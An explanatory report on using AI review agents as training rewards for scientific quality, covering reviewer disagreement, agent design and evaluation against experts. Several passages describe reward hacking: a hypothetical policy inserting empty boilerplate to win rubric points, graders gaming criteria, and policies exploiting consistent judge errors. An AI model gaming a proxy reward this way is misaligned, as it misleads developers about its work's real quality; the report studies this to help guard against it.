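# Using an AI Reviewer as a Reward for Scientific Quality: How It Works, How It Is Gamed, and What Human Checking Adds

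## Why scientific quality has no ready-made reward

An AI reviewer is a language model that reads a scientific paper or research plan and returns criticisms and a score, roughly as a human peer reviewer does. Some developers use those scores to train other language models to write better papers and plans, because nobody has a procedure that computes whether a piece of research is good. In mathematics and programming, the training signal can come from a computer checking a formal proof or running a program.

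The training method is reinforcement learning. The policy, which is the model being trained, receives a task and produces several attempts at it. Some procedure gives each attempt a number, the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. If *g* is a research goal from the training set, *p* a plan that the policy writes for it and *r*(*g*, *p*) the reward, training searches for the policy that maximises the average of *r*(*g*, *p*). Any merit of a plan that does not affect *r* has no effect on what the policy learns.

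In mathematics and code, as *PaperGym* (2026) notes, every training problem comes with an answer that a machine can check. A short program compares the policy's final number with the stored solution, or runs the policy's code against a suite of tests. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) ranks such checks in eight tiers by how independent the verdict is of the agent under test. Proof assistants rank highest because they verify each step of a formal proof and cannot be persuaded to accept a wrong one. Executable tests come next, then physical instruments and simulators. Human experts, whom an author can mislead, rank sixth. A language model's opinion ranks last because the model has known biases and a text can contain hidden instructions to it. The upper tiers have limits too. A program that passes its tests works on the inputs those tests cover, and an equation can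 fit the data without being the true law.

Research plans can't be scored with the most reliable kinds of check. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) write in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* that the ideal test would be to carry out the plan and look at the results, but that this is slow and expensive. They add that in medicine, which has no faithful simulator, trying out flawed plans from a model still in training would be unethical. Comparing a plan with a stored answer also fails, because a research question can have many valid plans, and one that looks nothing like the published study may be just as good.

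### What reviewers mean by quality

A finished paper already contains its results, so a reviewer has more to judge. The 2026 reviewing guidelines of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, list four criteria. They use "quality" narrowly to mean soundness, which is whether the methods fit the question and the evidence supports the claims. Clarity means that the paper informs its reader, ideally well enough for an expert to reproduce the results. Significance is whether other people will use or build on the work. Originality is whether the paper offers new insight and explains how it differs from earlier work.

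A paper can do well on some of these and fail on another. The guidelines give the example of a submission proving that a linear classifier cannot separate a nonlinear boundary. Even if the proof were rigorous, the writing clear and the fact important, the paper would fail on originality because readers already know the fact. The standards also depend on the kind of contribution. A theory paper needs no experiments, while a negative result has to contradict a widely held belief.

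Some parts of soundness can be checked immediately. Someone can rerun the analysis if the authors have shared the necessary materials, but often they have not. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) summarises SCORE, a large programme on the social and behavioural sciences. Its teams found data available for 24% of 600 papers. They reran the analyses of 143 papers and got approximately the published result for 74% and precisely the published result for 54%. A literature search can show that an idea is not original by finding an earlier paper with the same idea, but finding none is only weak evidence that the idea is new.

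It takes much longer to learn whether a finding holds in new data. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues attempted to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018, as part of SCORE. By the usual criterion, a statistically significant effect in the same pattern as the original, 49.3% of the papers replicated. Across thirteen criteria, replication rates ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. A reward based on replication would therefore arrive years late, and someone would still have to choose the criterion.

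Influence also takes years to show, and reviewers' scores predict it poorly. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) followed up on submissions to NeurIPS 2014 seven years later. Review scores had no significant correlation with citations among the 414 accepted papers (0.05) and a weak one among the 680 rejected papers that could be traced (0.22). One of those rejected papers had more citations than all but two of the accepted papers. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) covers nine years of ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, and reports essentially no relation between scores and a citation-based measure of how disruptive a paper was. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025) reports that at a third conference, ICML 2023, authors' rankings of their own submissions predicted citations better than reviewers' scores did.

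*Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) reports contrary evidence, with human scores and citations correlating at about 0.4 among both accepted and rejected ICLR papers. But that sample held 126 papers, all with at least one citation, and the larger samples point the other way. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that reviewers are better at spotting weak papers than at telling which of the good ones will matter, which seems about right. Citations are also only a proxy for scientific worth. They don't capture qualities such as whether a question was worth asking or an insight is deep, which remain matters of judgement.

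### How far experts disagree

If the reward has to come from judgement, it matters how stable judgement is. NeurIPS has measured this twice. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues ran the larger test, the 2021 consistency experiment, as that year's programme chairs and reported it in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). They picked 10% of submissions at random and assigned each one two area chairs (senior members who recommend a decision) and twice the usual number of reviewers, then split these people at random into two committees. Neither committee knew the other existed, but the submitting authors did, and they had to answer each set of reviews independently.

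The analysis covers the 882 duplicated papers still under review when the first reviews went out. One committee accepted 206 of them and the other accepted 195, with 99 papers in common. The committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23.0%. Random decisions at the same average acceptance rate, 22.7%, would have led to disagreement on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773 = 35.1% of papers, so the process did carry information, but the result was closer to chance than to perfect agreement. On average, each committee rejected about half (50.6%) of the papers the other accepted. The 23.0% slightly understates disagreement because it counts as agreement the 118 papers whose authors withdrew them after seeing the reviews. Without those papers, the rate is 26.6%.

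The two committees agreed least about which papers were best. One chose 29 papers for talks or spotlights and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Discussion barely increased their agreement. The correlation between their average scores was 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 after.

Area chairs and their seniors gave feedback on 99 of the disputed papers, and 48% of their answers described a borderline paper that could have gone either way. If near misses count as agreement, the disagreement rate falls to 16.0%. In other cases, the experts differed over how much a contribution was worth, or one committee had found a wrong proof, a methodological flaw or close prior work that the other had missed. More careful reading would settle disagreements over missed problems, which have a right answer, but not differences over worth. Some authors also put their effort into answering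 whichever set of reviews looked more promising, which may have skewed the experiment's results somewhat.

The 2014 experiment, on 166 papers, gave a similar rate of 25.9%. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, points out that these two experiments remain the only direct measurements, and estimates from public scores that two committees at ICLR would have disagreed on 20–25% of papers between 2017 and 2025. That estimate may be low, because the same method gave 21.9% for NeurIPS 2021, where the measured rate was 26.6%. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, looked at reviewers' first ratings, before any discussion. In their model, the correlation between two independent readings of one paper fell from 0.27 in 2023 to 0.19 for the 2027 conference, where a rerun with new reviewers would accept 47% of the originally accepted papers again. Reviewers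 of the same paper disagreed no more than before, at least up to 2025, but the papers had bunched together around the acceptance line, so an ordinary difference of opinion is now larger relative to the differences between papers. This problem is probably worse for a training reward, which has to rank attempts by one model at one task.

So what would a "true" score be? Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, split each rating into parts:

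*y*ᵢⱼ = *f*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ + *ε*ᵢⱼ

Here *y*ᵢⱼ is reviewer *j*'s score for paper *i*, *f*ᵢ is the assessment shared by all reviewers of that paper, *b*ⱼ is the reviewer's general harshness or generosity, and *ε*ᵢⱼ is that reviewer's particular opinion of that paper. The fitted variances of *f*, *b* and *ε* were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27, so after adjusting for harshness, shared assessment and personal opinion each account for about half of the remaining variation. They suspect that part of the personal half comes from reviewers weighing soundness, clarity, originality and significance differently, which more careful reading would not remove.

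The natural candidate for a paper's true score is *f*ᵢ, which is a consensus among reviewers. More reviewers would estimate that consensus better, but it can still be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that both accept papers by the length of their reference lists. The committees' decisions would agree without reflecting the papers' quality. A single score is best read as an estimate of the average score that a certain population of reviewers would give, with some weighting of the criteria built in.

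### The case for a proxy

Developers who want to train on research anyway need a proxy reward, a score that stands in for a quality they cannot compute. It usually comes from an LLM judge, a language model that grades the output of another model or a person. This report uses "review agent" for an LLM judge that reads a whole paper or plan, sometimes with search or other tools, and returns criticisms along with a score. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes one example, the Automated Reviewer, built to grade papers by the AI Scientist, a system that runs its own machine-learning experiments and writes them up. The reviewer scores soundness, presentation and contribution, lists strengths and weaknesses, and recommends acceptance or rejection.

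A judge of this kind can teach the policy something only if judging is easier than producing, which it often is. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of Sudoku, which takes many trials to solve but only a moment to check. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) attributes the difference to search, because a producer has to find a good candidate among a vast number of possible ones, while a judge only has to assess the one it is given. It adds that where no exact check exists, picking outputs by an approximate judgement raises their expected quality but guarantees nothing about any one of them. Language models show this gap too, since they can prefer a stronger model's answers to their own without being able to match them, as *The Future of Facts* (2026) observes. Among people, SCORE's forecasters predicted which findings would replicate without running any studies,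 with success rates of 76% and 78% under two methods. However, none of the programme's three automated forecasting methods was consistently effective, so the human result does not automatically carry over to machines.

Judging an answer is not always much easier than producing one. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that on two popular benchmarks, judging whether an answer was right without a reference answer was almost as hard for language models as producing it. Judging usually became much easier when the models had a reference. For research, this suggests giving the judge something the author lacks.

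Goel and colleagues did this. They had a language model read published papers and extract from each a research goal and a rubric listing ten things a good plan for that goal should contain. The policy was given only the goal, while the judge, a frozen copy of the same model from before training, was also given the rubric. One goal was to build a system that keeps rewriting software documentation so that language models can use it better. Its rubric required the system to work out when to stop rewriting, which the goal didn't mention. A model that might omit this point from its own plan can still check whether another plan covers it. Although the judge was no more capable than the policy had been before training, machine-learning experts preferred the trained policy's plans to the original model's in 70% of comparisons.

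### What optimisation does to a proxy

The worry is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops tracking what it measured once people optimise it. We can write the proxy as *r* = *q* + *e*, where *q* is the quality the developers want and *e* is the judge's error. On ordinary plans *e* may be modest, so ranking by *r* comes close to ranking by *q*. But training moves the policy beyond ordinary plans, towards anything that raises *r*. When better research gets hard to produce, the policy can raise *r* just as well by increasing *e*.

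Goel and colleagues saw signs of this in their own run. After about 120 training steps, the judge's scores kept rising, but scores from a stronger model not used in training began to diverge from them. They took their final model from step 100. Even so, the experts who preferred its plans overall found them less feasible than the original model's, favoring them on feasibility in only 36.4% of comparisons.

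Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward while the quality it stands for stays the same or falls. Suppose a judge awards one point for each of ten rubric items, and one item reads "the plan controls for confounders" (other factors that could explain the result). Early in training, the policy earns the point by naming a likely confounder, such as the patients' age, and matching the two groups on it. Later, some of its plans address confounders only with the sentence "We will rigorously control for all relevant confounders", and the judge gives them the point too. The sentence is easier to write and fits any plan, so training makes it more common. The policy soon adds similar sentences for the other items, and the average score climbs from six to nine while the experiments get worse. This requires no intention to deceive, because training simply makes the policy more likely to write what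 earned points.

Training can exploit the judge in this example because it makes the same mistake every time. Errors that vary at random from one reading to the next mostly slow learning down, because no writing habit can reliably benefit from them. The variation in human reviewers' scores is partly random in this way. A perfectly consistent judge could therefore be more dangerous to train against. For example, a policy trained against Cortes and Lawrence's reference-counting committee would learn to write longer bibliographies.

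## Building a review agent that gives a score

The ways a policy can exploit a review agent depend on what the agent reads and how it converts that into a score. The builder has to choose the agent's inputs, the format of its score, and whether to prompt a general-purpose language model or train one on past reviews.

### What the agent reads

The simplest input for a review agent is the abstract. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?*, a survey by Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), describes early systems that predicted whether a conference would accept a paper from its abstract and metadata. But an abstract contains a paper's claims without the evidence, so a policy trained with such a system as its reward would learn only to make more attractive claims.

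An agent with the full text can compare a paper's claims with its results. *ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) gives the example of a paper whose introduction claims robustness across domains but whose experiments cover only one. But an agent may still not see the whole paper. ProReviewer's agent works on extracted text and cannot see figures. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (Su, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cuts off the appendix and the reference list so that the paper fits into the model's input. A policy trained against that agent would get no extra reward for getting a proof in the appendix right.

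Running a paper's code would show whether it produces the reported numbers, which reading the paper cannot show. Running the code requires complete materials, and computing time for every attempt the policy makes. Four recent agents, paperreview.ai, ReviewRL, ProReviewer and InternReviewer, all judge results by reading about them, so they would probably miss a table of invented but consistent numbers.

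To judge a paper's originality, the agent needs other papers to compare it with. *Tech Overview*, by Jiang and Ng, describes how their free reviewing service, paperreview.ai, finds them. The service converts the PDF to text and checks that it is an academic paper. A language model then writes broad and narrow search queries about the paper's baselines, problem and techniques. The search returns preprints from arXiv, an open archive, and the agent picks the most relevant by title and abstract. For each one, it either uses the abstract or has a model summarise the full text, focusing on particular questions. It then writes the review from the paper and these summaries. Jiang and Ng expect reviews to be less accurate in fields with little recent work on arXiv.

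*ReviewRL* (Zeng, Tian et al., 2025) measured how much such a search helps. When the trained review model was not given the retrieved papers, an LLM judge's ratings of it fell from 4.52 to 4.35 out of 5 for factual correctness and from 4.18 to 4.04 for analytical depth. Both drops are small, and they may be partly due to testing the model without an input it had always had in training.

The search also needs a cut-off date, or the agent will fault an old paper for ignoring later work. Su and colleagues set theirs 120 days before the conference deadline. This is fair to authors, but it prevents InternReviewer from detecting when a paper repeats work from the four months before the deadline.

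### Scores, comparisons and rubrics

An absolute score is the simplest format, because reinforcement learning can use the number directly. Jiang and Ng's model rates seven things: originality, the importance of the question, support for the claims, soundness of the experiments, clarity, value to the community, and how well the paper explains its relation to earlier work. A linear regression, fitted to human scores for 150 submissions to ICLR 2025, then combines these ratings into an overall score.

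On 147 other submissions, this number had a rank correlation of 0.42 with one human reviewer's score, while two human reviewers correlated at 0.41. Jiang and Ng take this as a sign that the agent is approaching human level. With so few papers the two figures are indistinguishable, and matching a single reviewer is a weak test. If reviewers' scores vary roughly as in Cortes and Lawrence's model, the reviewers' shared assessment would itself correlate with one reviewer at about √0.41 = 0.64, so an agent could reach 0.42 and still differ considerably from that assessment. The agent was worse than a human reviewer at predicting acceptance. A randomly chosen accepted paper outscored a randomly chosen rejected one 75% of the time by the agent's score and 84% of the time by one human's, although the human scores had an advantage because they were used in making the decisions. *AI Scientist Mission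 Control (AIMC)* (2026) already uses the agent's scores as the baseline quality assessment for a collection of AI-generated papers.

In a second format, pairwise comparison, the judge only picks the better of two texts. This removes the need for a stable scale, but a bad plan still wins if the other is worse. Comparing every pair among eight attempts also takes 28 comparisons, while scoring them individually takes eight scores. The result can also depend on which text comes first. Su and colleagues had a language model compare InternReviewer's reviews with those of the model it started from, and ran the test three times in each order. InternReviewer won 60%, 50% and 35% of comparisons in one order, and 35%, 25% and 45% in the other. These are all multiples of 5%, which suggests as few as 20 comparisons per run. The size of the order effect is therefore uncertain, but a policy trained on a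 reward this unstable would mostly learn noise.

The third format is a rubric. Let criterion *i* have weight *w*ᵢ, which is positive for something a plan should contain and negative for something it should not. Let *m*ᵢ be 1 if the judge finds that thing in the plan and 0 if not. One common form of the reward is

*r* = [ Σ over positive weights of *w*ᵢ*m*ᵢ + Σ over negative weights of |*w*ᵢ|(1 − *m*ᵢ) ] / Σ|*w*ᵢ|

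Suppose a rubric for a medical study gives 5 points for a control group, 3 for a sample size calculation, and −2 for choosing the main outcome after seeing the data. A plan with a control group, no calculation, and a main outcome fixed in advance earns (5 + 0 + 2)/10 = 0.7. If the plan left the choice of outcome open, it would earn 0.5. A blank page earns 0.2 because it contains nothing undesirable.

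A rubric shows where the points came from, and people can correct it one item at a time. But adding up points lets strengths make up for a serious flaw. In this example, a plan with no control group can still earn 0.5, even if the missing control group makes the study worthless. The score also depends on who wrote the items. Goel and colleagues had one language model propose items from published papers and a different one check each item against a list of guidelines, then kept the ten best.

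In *Reward Modeling for Scientific Writing Evaluation*, Şahinuç, Dutta and Gurevych (2026) trained graders that take their criteria from the prompt. They argue that most existing reward models learn from pairwise preferences or a fixed rubric and do badly when the criteria change. Their prompt contains the text, the criteria with a scoring scale, and an example for each possible score. The model writes out its reasoning and then a score. In the first stage of training, the reward is 1.5 for the correct score, 0.5 for a wrong score that is on the scale, and less for anything malformed. In the second stage, the model rereads the criteria and may revise its score. The reward is then 1 for correcting a mistake, 0.5 for staying right, −0.5 for staying wrong, and −1 for abandoning a right answer. In early experiments, the graders wrote answers that dealt only with the scoring criteria, a form of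 reward gaming, so Şahinuç and colleagues added a penalty for very short and very long outputs.

After the first stage, the grader correctly judged how useful a review was to authors 71% of the time, compared with 49% for the model it started from and 60% for OpenAI's o3-mini. The evidence that this skill transfers to new criteria is weaker. In one test outside the training data, the grader had to judge whether two summaries agreed about a paper's novelty, and the second stage raised its accuracy from 61% to 74%. However, 56 of the 76 pairs agreed, so a grader that always answered "yes" would also have scored 74%. These models grade only pieces of scientific writing, such as related-work sections and reviews, not the science of a whole paper.

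### Prompting a general model or training on reviews

Developers can build a review agent by prompting an existing model, as with The AI Scientist's Automated Reviewer. This needs no training data, and they can switch to a better model when one comes out. Wu and colleagues report the common complaint that prompted models write generic reviews and praise too much. Some developers therefore train models on human reviews. OpenReviewer was trained on 79,000 of them, and CycleReviewer was trained to imitate human scores so that it could supply a reward to a model that writes papers.

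Zeng and colleagues compared the two approaches on 472 ICLR 2025 papers. A general 7-billion-parameter model's scores had a correlation of 0.16 with the average human score. The correlation was 0.33 for a version ten times larger and 0.63 for ReviewRL, which started from the small model. The 0.63 is not comparable with paperreview.ai's 0.42, because the test set held unusually many very good and very bad papers, and an average of several reviewers is easier to predict than one.

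The ReviewRL model first learned to imitate written reviews with their reasoning, which brought the correlation to 0.34, and then went through reinforcement learning. When Zeng and colleagues skipped the imitation step, the model gave almost every paper about a 6. Many of the human averages in the training data lie between 5 and 6, so this was a safe guess. They also trained on fewer papers with middling scores and more with extreme ones, but this alone did not solve the problem.

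The reward in the second step mixes a rule with a judgement. If *s* is the average human score and *ŝ* the model's, the rule-based part starts from

*R*_rating = exp(−(*s* − *ŝ*)² / 2*σ*²)

which is 1 for a perfect match and falls towards 0 as the scores move apart. The rule subtracts a penalty for each missing part of the review and keeps the result between 0 and 1. The judged part, *R*_judge, is 1 if a second language model prefers the review to a reference review and 0 if it does not. The reward is half of each. Take *σ* = 1, a complete review, and no rescaling of the rating term. A model that gives 5 to a paper with an average of 6 gets a rule-based reward of 0.61. Its total is 0.80 if the judge prefers its review and 0.30 if not.

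An LLM judge rated the written reviews no better after training with the rule alone than after imitation. Human scores can train the agent to give a score, but something else has to assess its written criticisms. Here that was another LLM judge, which makes errors of its own.

Training seems to matter less for large models. Fang and colleagues ran ProReviewer's procedure on an untrained 397-billion-parameter model and a trained 8-billion-parameter one. The large model's reviews were better on three of four quality measures and equal on the fourth, actionability. However, its scores matched human scores less closely, at 0.72 compared with 0.88 for the small model, where 1 is a perfect match. A developer might therefore prefer the large model for usable criticisms and the small trained one if they need only a score.

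Past reviews also reflect one community's habits. ICLR publishes its reviews and scores, and paperreview.ai, ReviewRL and ProReviewer all learned to score papers mainly or entirely from them. The philosopher Lee (2026) warns that the technical demands of such tools favour large data sets over suitable ones. A reward fitted to ICLR scores measures what machine-learning reviewers liked in recent years, which may not carry over to other kinds of research, such as clinical trials.

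### Tying each criticism to evidence

A developer can't tell from a score alone whether the agent had good reasons for it. ProReviewer addresses this by keeping a log as it reads. It starts with only the title and table of contents, and at each step it opens a section, looks up a table or equation, or finishes. It logs the paper's claims, questions that come up, and notes on what it found. It first marks each claim "to be verified" and later changes that to supported, weak or invalid. Every strength and weakness in the final review must cite log entries, and the software rejects any point that cites nothing or cites an entry that does not exist. For example, a complaint about too few baselines might cite one claim, one question and one note.

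The training reward penalises invalid steps and gives credit for a complete review, for technical depth and grounding as rated by an LLM judge, and for a score close to the human average. The last term, 1 − error/9, is lenient. A score two points off still earns 0.78, compared with 0.14 under ReviewRL's formula with *σ* = 1. The share of valid reviews rose from 29.2% to 98.7% during reinforcement learning, so much of what the model learned was simply to follow the procedure.

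People can use the log to check the agent's reasoning. Two reviewers examined 120 criticisms and praises from 30 papers. The cited log entries supported 98.3% of these points, but only 87.2% of the entries were faithful to the paper, and 84.2% of the points passed both tests. The agent had read numbers from the wrong row or column of a table, or added explanations that the paper never gave. Most of the errors therefore occurred when the agent read the paper, and comparing the review only with the log would have missed them.

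Such an audit also misses flaws that the agent never mentioned. Fang and colleagues tested for these with 115 papers from an earlier data set by Nils Dycke and Gurevych, who had inserted one logical error into each. ProReviewer reported 27% of the errors, compared with 21% for the best competing system. ProReviewer sometimes recorded an error in its log but left it out of the review.

Su and colleagues went further and removed the LLM judge from the reward. They trained InternReviewer on the sum of four parts:

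- *Similarity.* A learned model, POLAR-7B, scores how closely the review resembles one that a human wrote for the same paper.
- *Format.* The review earns points for having the required sections and for a length between 2,000 and 10,000 characters.
- *Search.* The agent gains 1 point for one or two rounds of literature search, and loses 1 for none and 0.6 for too many.
- *Citations.* The citations in the text must match the reference list, and every reference must appear in the log of search results. One invented reference costs the whole review a point.

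The format and search scores reached their maximum within 100 training steps. The score for citing only retrieved papers, whose minimum is −1, rose from −0.82 to 0.86. This matters because an invented reference can discredit an otherwise good criticism. But the check only confirms that a cited paper exists and that the agent found it, not that it supports the point. The similarity score still depends on a model's judgment, and it gives little credit for a true flaw that the human reviewer missed.

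Training improved the checkable parts of the reviews much more than it raised people's preference for them. Annotators preferred InternReviewer's reviews to human-written ones in 85% of comparisons, compared with 80% for the untrained starting model's. They preferred GPT-5.2's reviews most often, at 90%, although GPT-5.2 did badly on the citation checks. InternReviewer gives no overall score because Su and colleagues left ratings out of the training data. The available ratings were from after the authors' replies, so they did not always match the first-round criticisms. A developer would have to add a scoring step before using InternReviewer as a reward.

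### Do detectable signals measure quality?

In *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, Hullman (2026) objects to the reasoning behind many of these tools. Hullman examined 23 recent papers that link signals a machine can detect to research quality, and found that they conflate two tasks. Integrity filtering checks that a paper is what it claims to be, meaning that its references exist, its text is not plagiarised, and its code produces the reported results. Failing these checks reveals a problem, but passing them does not show that the paper is good. Epistemic filtering uses signals such as replication, robustness to changes in the analysis, or preregistration (publishing the analysis plan before collecting data) to decide which work is more valuable. Hullman accepts using AI for integrity filtering but argues that nobody has justified using these signals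 to judge quality.

Replication is an imperfect guide to whether a finding is true. A real effect may fail to replicate because the study was too small or its measurements too noisy, and a false one may replicate every time, as when a model beats its rivals on a benchmark because the test questions leaked into its training data. Preregistration makes error rates easier to interpret, but requiring it penalises exploratory work, which has driven much of the progress in machine learning. The same evidence can also help answer one question but not another. In a statistical model fitted to psychology studies, Hullman found that a significant result or a successful replication helped to identify effects that were large relative to the noise, but did not help to decide whether the reported direction of an effect was correct.

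The second half of the argument is that people who are paid for what someone can observe put less effort into what no one observes. Authors would add robustness checks and neglect theory. In a blog post, *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (2026), Hullman concludes that any automated policy for allocating attention can be gamed. Leaving the decision to human reviewers doesn't solve the problem, because they tend to rely too much on the flags they see, and they can hardly know what a flag means if its designers don't. Hullman proposes that designers state what each signal is evidence for, which decision it should inform and how it could fail. The argument is mainly about conferences, but it applies more strongly to training, where no interest in good science restrains the model from gaming the score.

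The designers' best reply is that they need not claim to measure scientific value. An agent trained on reviewers' scores imitates broad expert judgement rather than applying a short list of reforms, and a rubric can test conditions that experts consider necessary for a particular project. *Into the Unknown* (2026) supports this. Scientists wrote rubrics for research directions before seeing any AI-written papers on them, and the automated verdict on whether a paper had met its direction agreed with the expert's in all 41 cases. Human review, the alternative, can be slow and noisy. Jiang and Ng built their service after meeting a student whose paper had been rejected six times in three years, with about six months between rounds of review.

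I find this reply convincing for feedback and for screening, but less so for a reward.

The same rubrics agreed with the experts only 69% of the time on quality and impact, and *Into the Unknown* leaves those judgements to expert review. A training run doesn't include that review. Once all of the policy's attempts meet the necessary conditions, they should all earn the same score, so any differences the policy still learns from come from the judge's mistakes.

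## Checking the review agent against expert judgement

Before training a policy against a review agent, a developer can estimate how often the agent is wrong by running it on papers that experts have already judged. They can compare the agent's scores and decisions with people's, have it read the same paper repeatedly, see whether it notices planted errors, or ask experts to choose between its reviews and human ones. An agent can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

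### Agreement with scores and decisions

Perfect agreement with human reviewers is impossible because they disagree among themselves. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) estimates how much, using 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences in fields including computer science, physics and medicine. It takes two papers from the same conference and checks, for example, whether their first-listed reviewers put them in the same order as their third-listed reviewers. The reviewers agreed 61.0% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement would be somewhat higher if the same people had read both papers, because a harsh reviewer on the better paper can reverse the order.

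The 61% agreement rate between reviewers gives a rough estimate of the best result an agent could get. Suppose each reviewer independently matches the consensus order of two papers with probability *a*. Two reviewers agree when both match it or neither does, which has probability *a*² + (1 − *a*)². Setting this to 0.61 gives *a* ≈ 0.73. An agent that always reproduced the consensus would therefore match a single reviewer on about 73% of pairs, and one that scored 61% would do as well as another reviewer.

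Yamada and colleagues tested their Automated Reviewer against ICLR's accept-or-reject decisions instead of single scores, using 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024 and a second set from 2025. A language model writes five reviews of each paper, following the NeurIPS guidelines, then acts as area chair and writes a meta-review that accepts or rejects the paper. The older papers' decisions might have been in the model's training data, but the 2025 papers came after its knowledge cutoff. The human figures for comparison come from the NeurIPS 2021 consistency experiment, with one committee's decisions used as the standard for judging the other's.

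| | Human committee | Automated Reviewer, 2017–2024 papers | Automated Reviewer, 2025 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Accuracy | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| F1 score | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Share of rejected papers it accepts | 17% | 45% | 52% |
| Share of accepted papers it rejects | 52% | 17% | 17% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of accepted papers that the reviewer accepts and the share of rejected papers that it rejects. On 2025 papers, these shares are 0.83 and 0.48 for the Automated Reviewer. For the human committee they are 0.48 and 0.83. The averages are identical, but the machine accepts 52% of the weak papers, compared with 17% for the committee, while the committee rejects about half of the good ones. The 52% has a margin of error of 10 percentage points either way, far too small to explain the difference from 17%.

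The accuracy and F1 figures can also mislead. On the older papers, a program that rejected everything would have matched the Automated Reviewer's accuracy of 0.65. The Automated Reviewer has a higher F1 score than the committee, but F1, which combines the share of acceptances that are correct with the share of good papers found, rises with the proportion of good papers in the test. ICLR had accepted about 44% of the 2025 set, roughly twice the acceptance rate in the NeurIPS experiment. If a quarter of the papers had been acceptable in both tests, the same error rates would have given F1 scores of about 0.49 for the Automated Reviewer and 0.48 for the committee.

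The difference in errors matters most when good papers are rare. Suppose that 10 of 100 papers deserve acceptance. With its 2025 error rates, the Automated Reviewer accepts 8.3 of those 10 and 46.8 of the other 90. About 15% of the 55 papers it accepts deserve acceptance. A committee with the human error rates accepts 4.8 good papers and 15.3 others, so about 24% of its 20 accepted papers deserve acceptance. The Automated Reviewer misses fewer good papers than the committee but rejects less than half of all the papers.

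A developer could make the Automated Reviewer stricter by requiring a higher score for acceptance. This would reduce wrong acceptances and increase wrong rejections, but the published error rates aren't enough to work out by how much. Strictness matters a great deal if the reward is the accept-or-reject decision, because more than half of the weak papers already earn full reward and improving them would not raise it. If the reward is the numerical score, the threshold has no effect, but the scores must still rank the policy's attempts correctly.

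Conference decisions can't test that, because they concern different papers by different people, and a policy's attempts at one task are much more alike. The test papers were also written by humans. Yamada and colleagues then used the Automated Reviewer to score papers by the AI Scientist, and inferred from the scores that newer language models write better papers. They sent only three of the AI-written papers to outside human reviewers.

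### Repeated readings

An agent's score for a paper may change from one reading to the next. Voss (2026), in *56.5% Score Drift*, reports on a study that Zongrui Yang's team at the University of Auckland published in October 2026. The team had language models review 200 papers from ICLR 2025 and 2026 ten times each under identical conditions, which produced nearly 14,000 reviews. The most consistent model, OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol, gave the same score all ten times for 56.5% of the papers. Two other OpenAI models, GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-6-Luna, did so for just over 30%. Most of the changes were small, with scores staying within one point for 91.5% to 100% of papers, depending on the model.

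Voss treats even a one-point change between readings as a basic failure of reviewing, which seems too harsh by the standard of human reviewers. In Cortes and Lawrence's model of NeurIPS scores, two people reading the same paper differ by about 1.4 points on average.

In training, though, one point can matter a lot because the policy learns from differences between attempts that may be nearly equal in quality. Suppose one plan is better than another by 0.3 points, and each reading adds a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The judge will score the worse plan higher about 34% of the time. Averaging five readings of each plan lowers this to about 17% but takes five times the compute.

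Averaging doesn't reduce errors that recur on every reading, and a repeatability test doesn't detect them. For example, the version of ReviewRL that gave almost every paper about a 6 would have done very well on the Auckland test.

Changing the model can affect the recommendation more than rerunning the same model. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, had four current models review 200 articles published in 2026 by 20 journals, including Nature, Science and Cell. Of the 800 reviews, 605 (75.6%) recommended major revision or rejection. One model did so for 17.5% of the articles and another for all of them. With the harshest model, a reward that treated major revision and rejection alike would have given all 200 articles the same value. These results also show that AI reviewers are not all as lenient as the Automated Reviewer. Leniency depends on the model, the instructions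 and the papers.

### Planted errors

An agent's scores can agree with people's for bad reasons, so some researchers insert a single mistake into a real paper and check whether the agent's review criticises it. *Beyond Imitation* (Clanuwat, 2026) argues that this tests a central and laborious part of reviewing, whereas most evaluations only measure how closely an agent imitates human reviews. When the inserted mistake is a contradiction, researchers also know exactly what the agent should find.

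The changes can be quite simple. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) gives several examples from a set of 145 errors:

- The abstract claims a speed-up of 2.5×, while the results still report 2.25×.
- A sentence says that a method "significantly outperforms the baseline" but now adds a *p*-value of 0.08, which misses the usual threshold of 0.05.
- A method that performed "comparably to prior methods" now "consistently surpasses" all of them.
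- The paper says that the model was tested on its own training data, while the setup section still describes separate data sets.

Detection rates vary widely. Hamroun planted one field-specific methodological or statistical flaw in each of the 200 journal articles. The worst model found 17.0% of the flaws and the best found 60.5%. ProReviewer's 27%, on logical errors, lies within that range. Clanuwat reports high detection rates for a system that works through the manuscript in detail before writing a review, and credits both the system's design and the underlying model. These results are hard to compare because the errors differ in difficulty. A reader can notice that two numbers conflict without knowing the field, but needs that knowledge to recognise an unsuitable statistical test.

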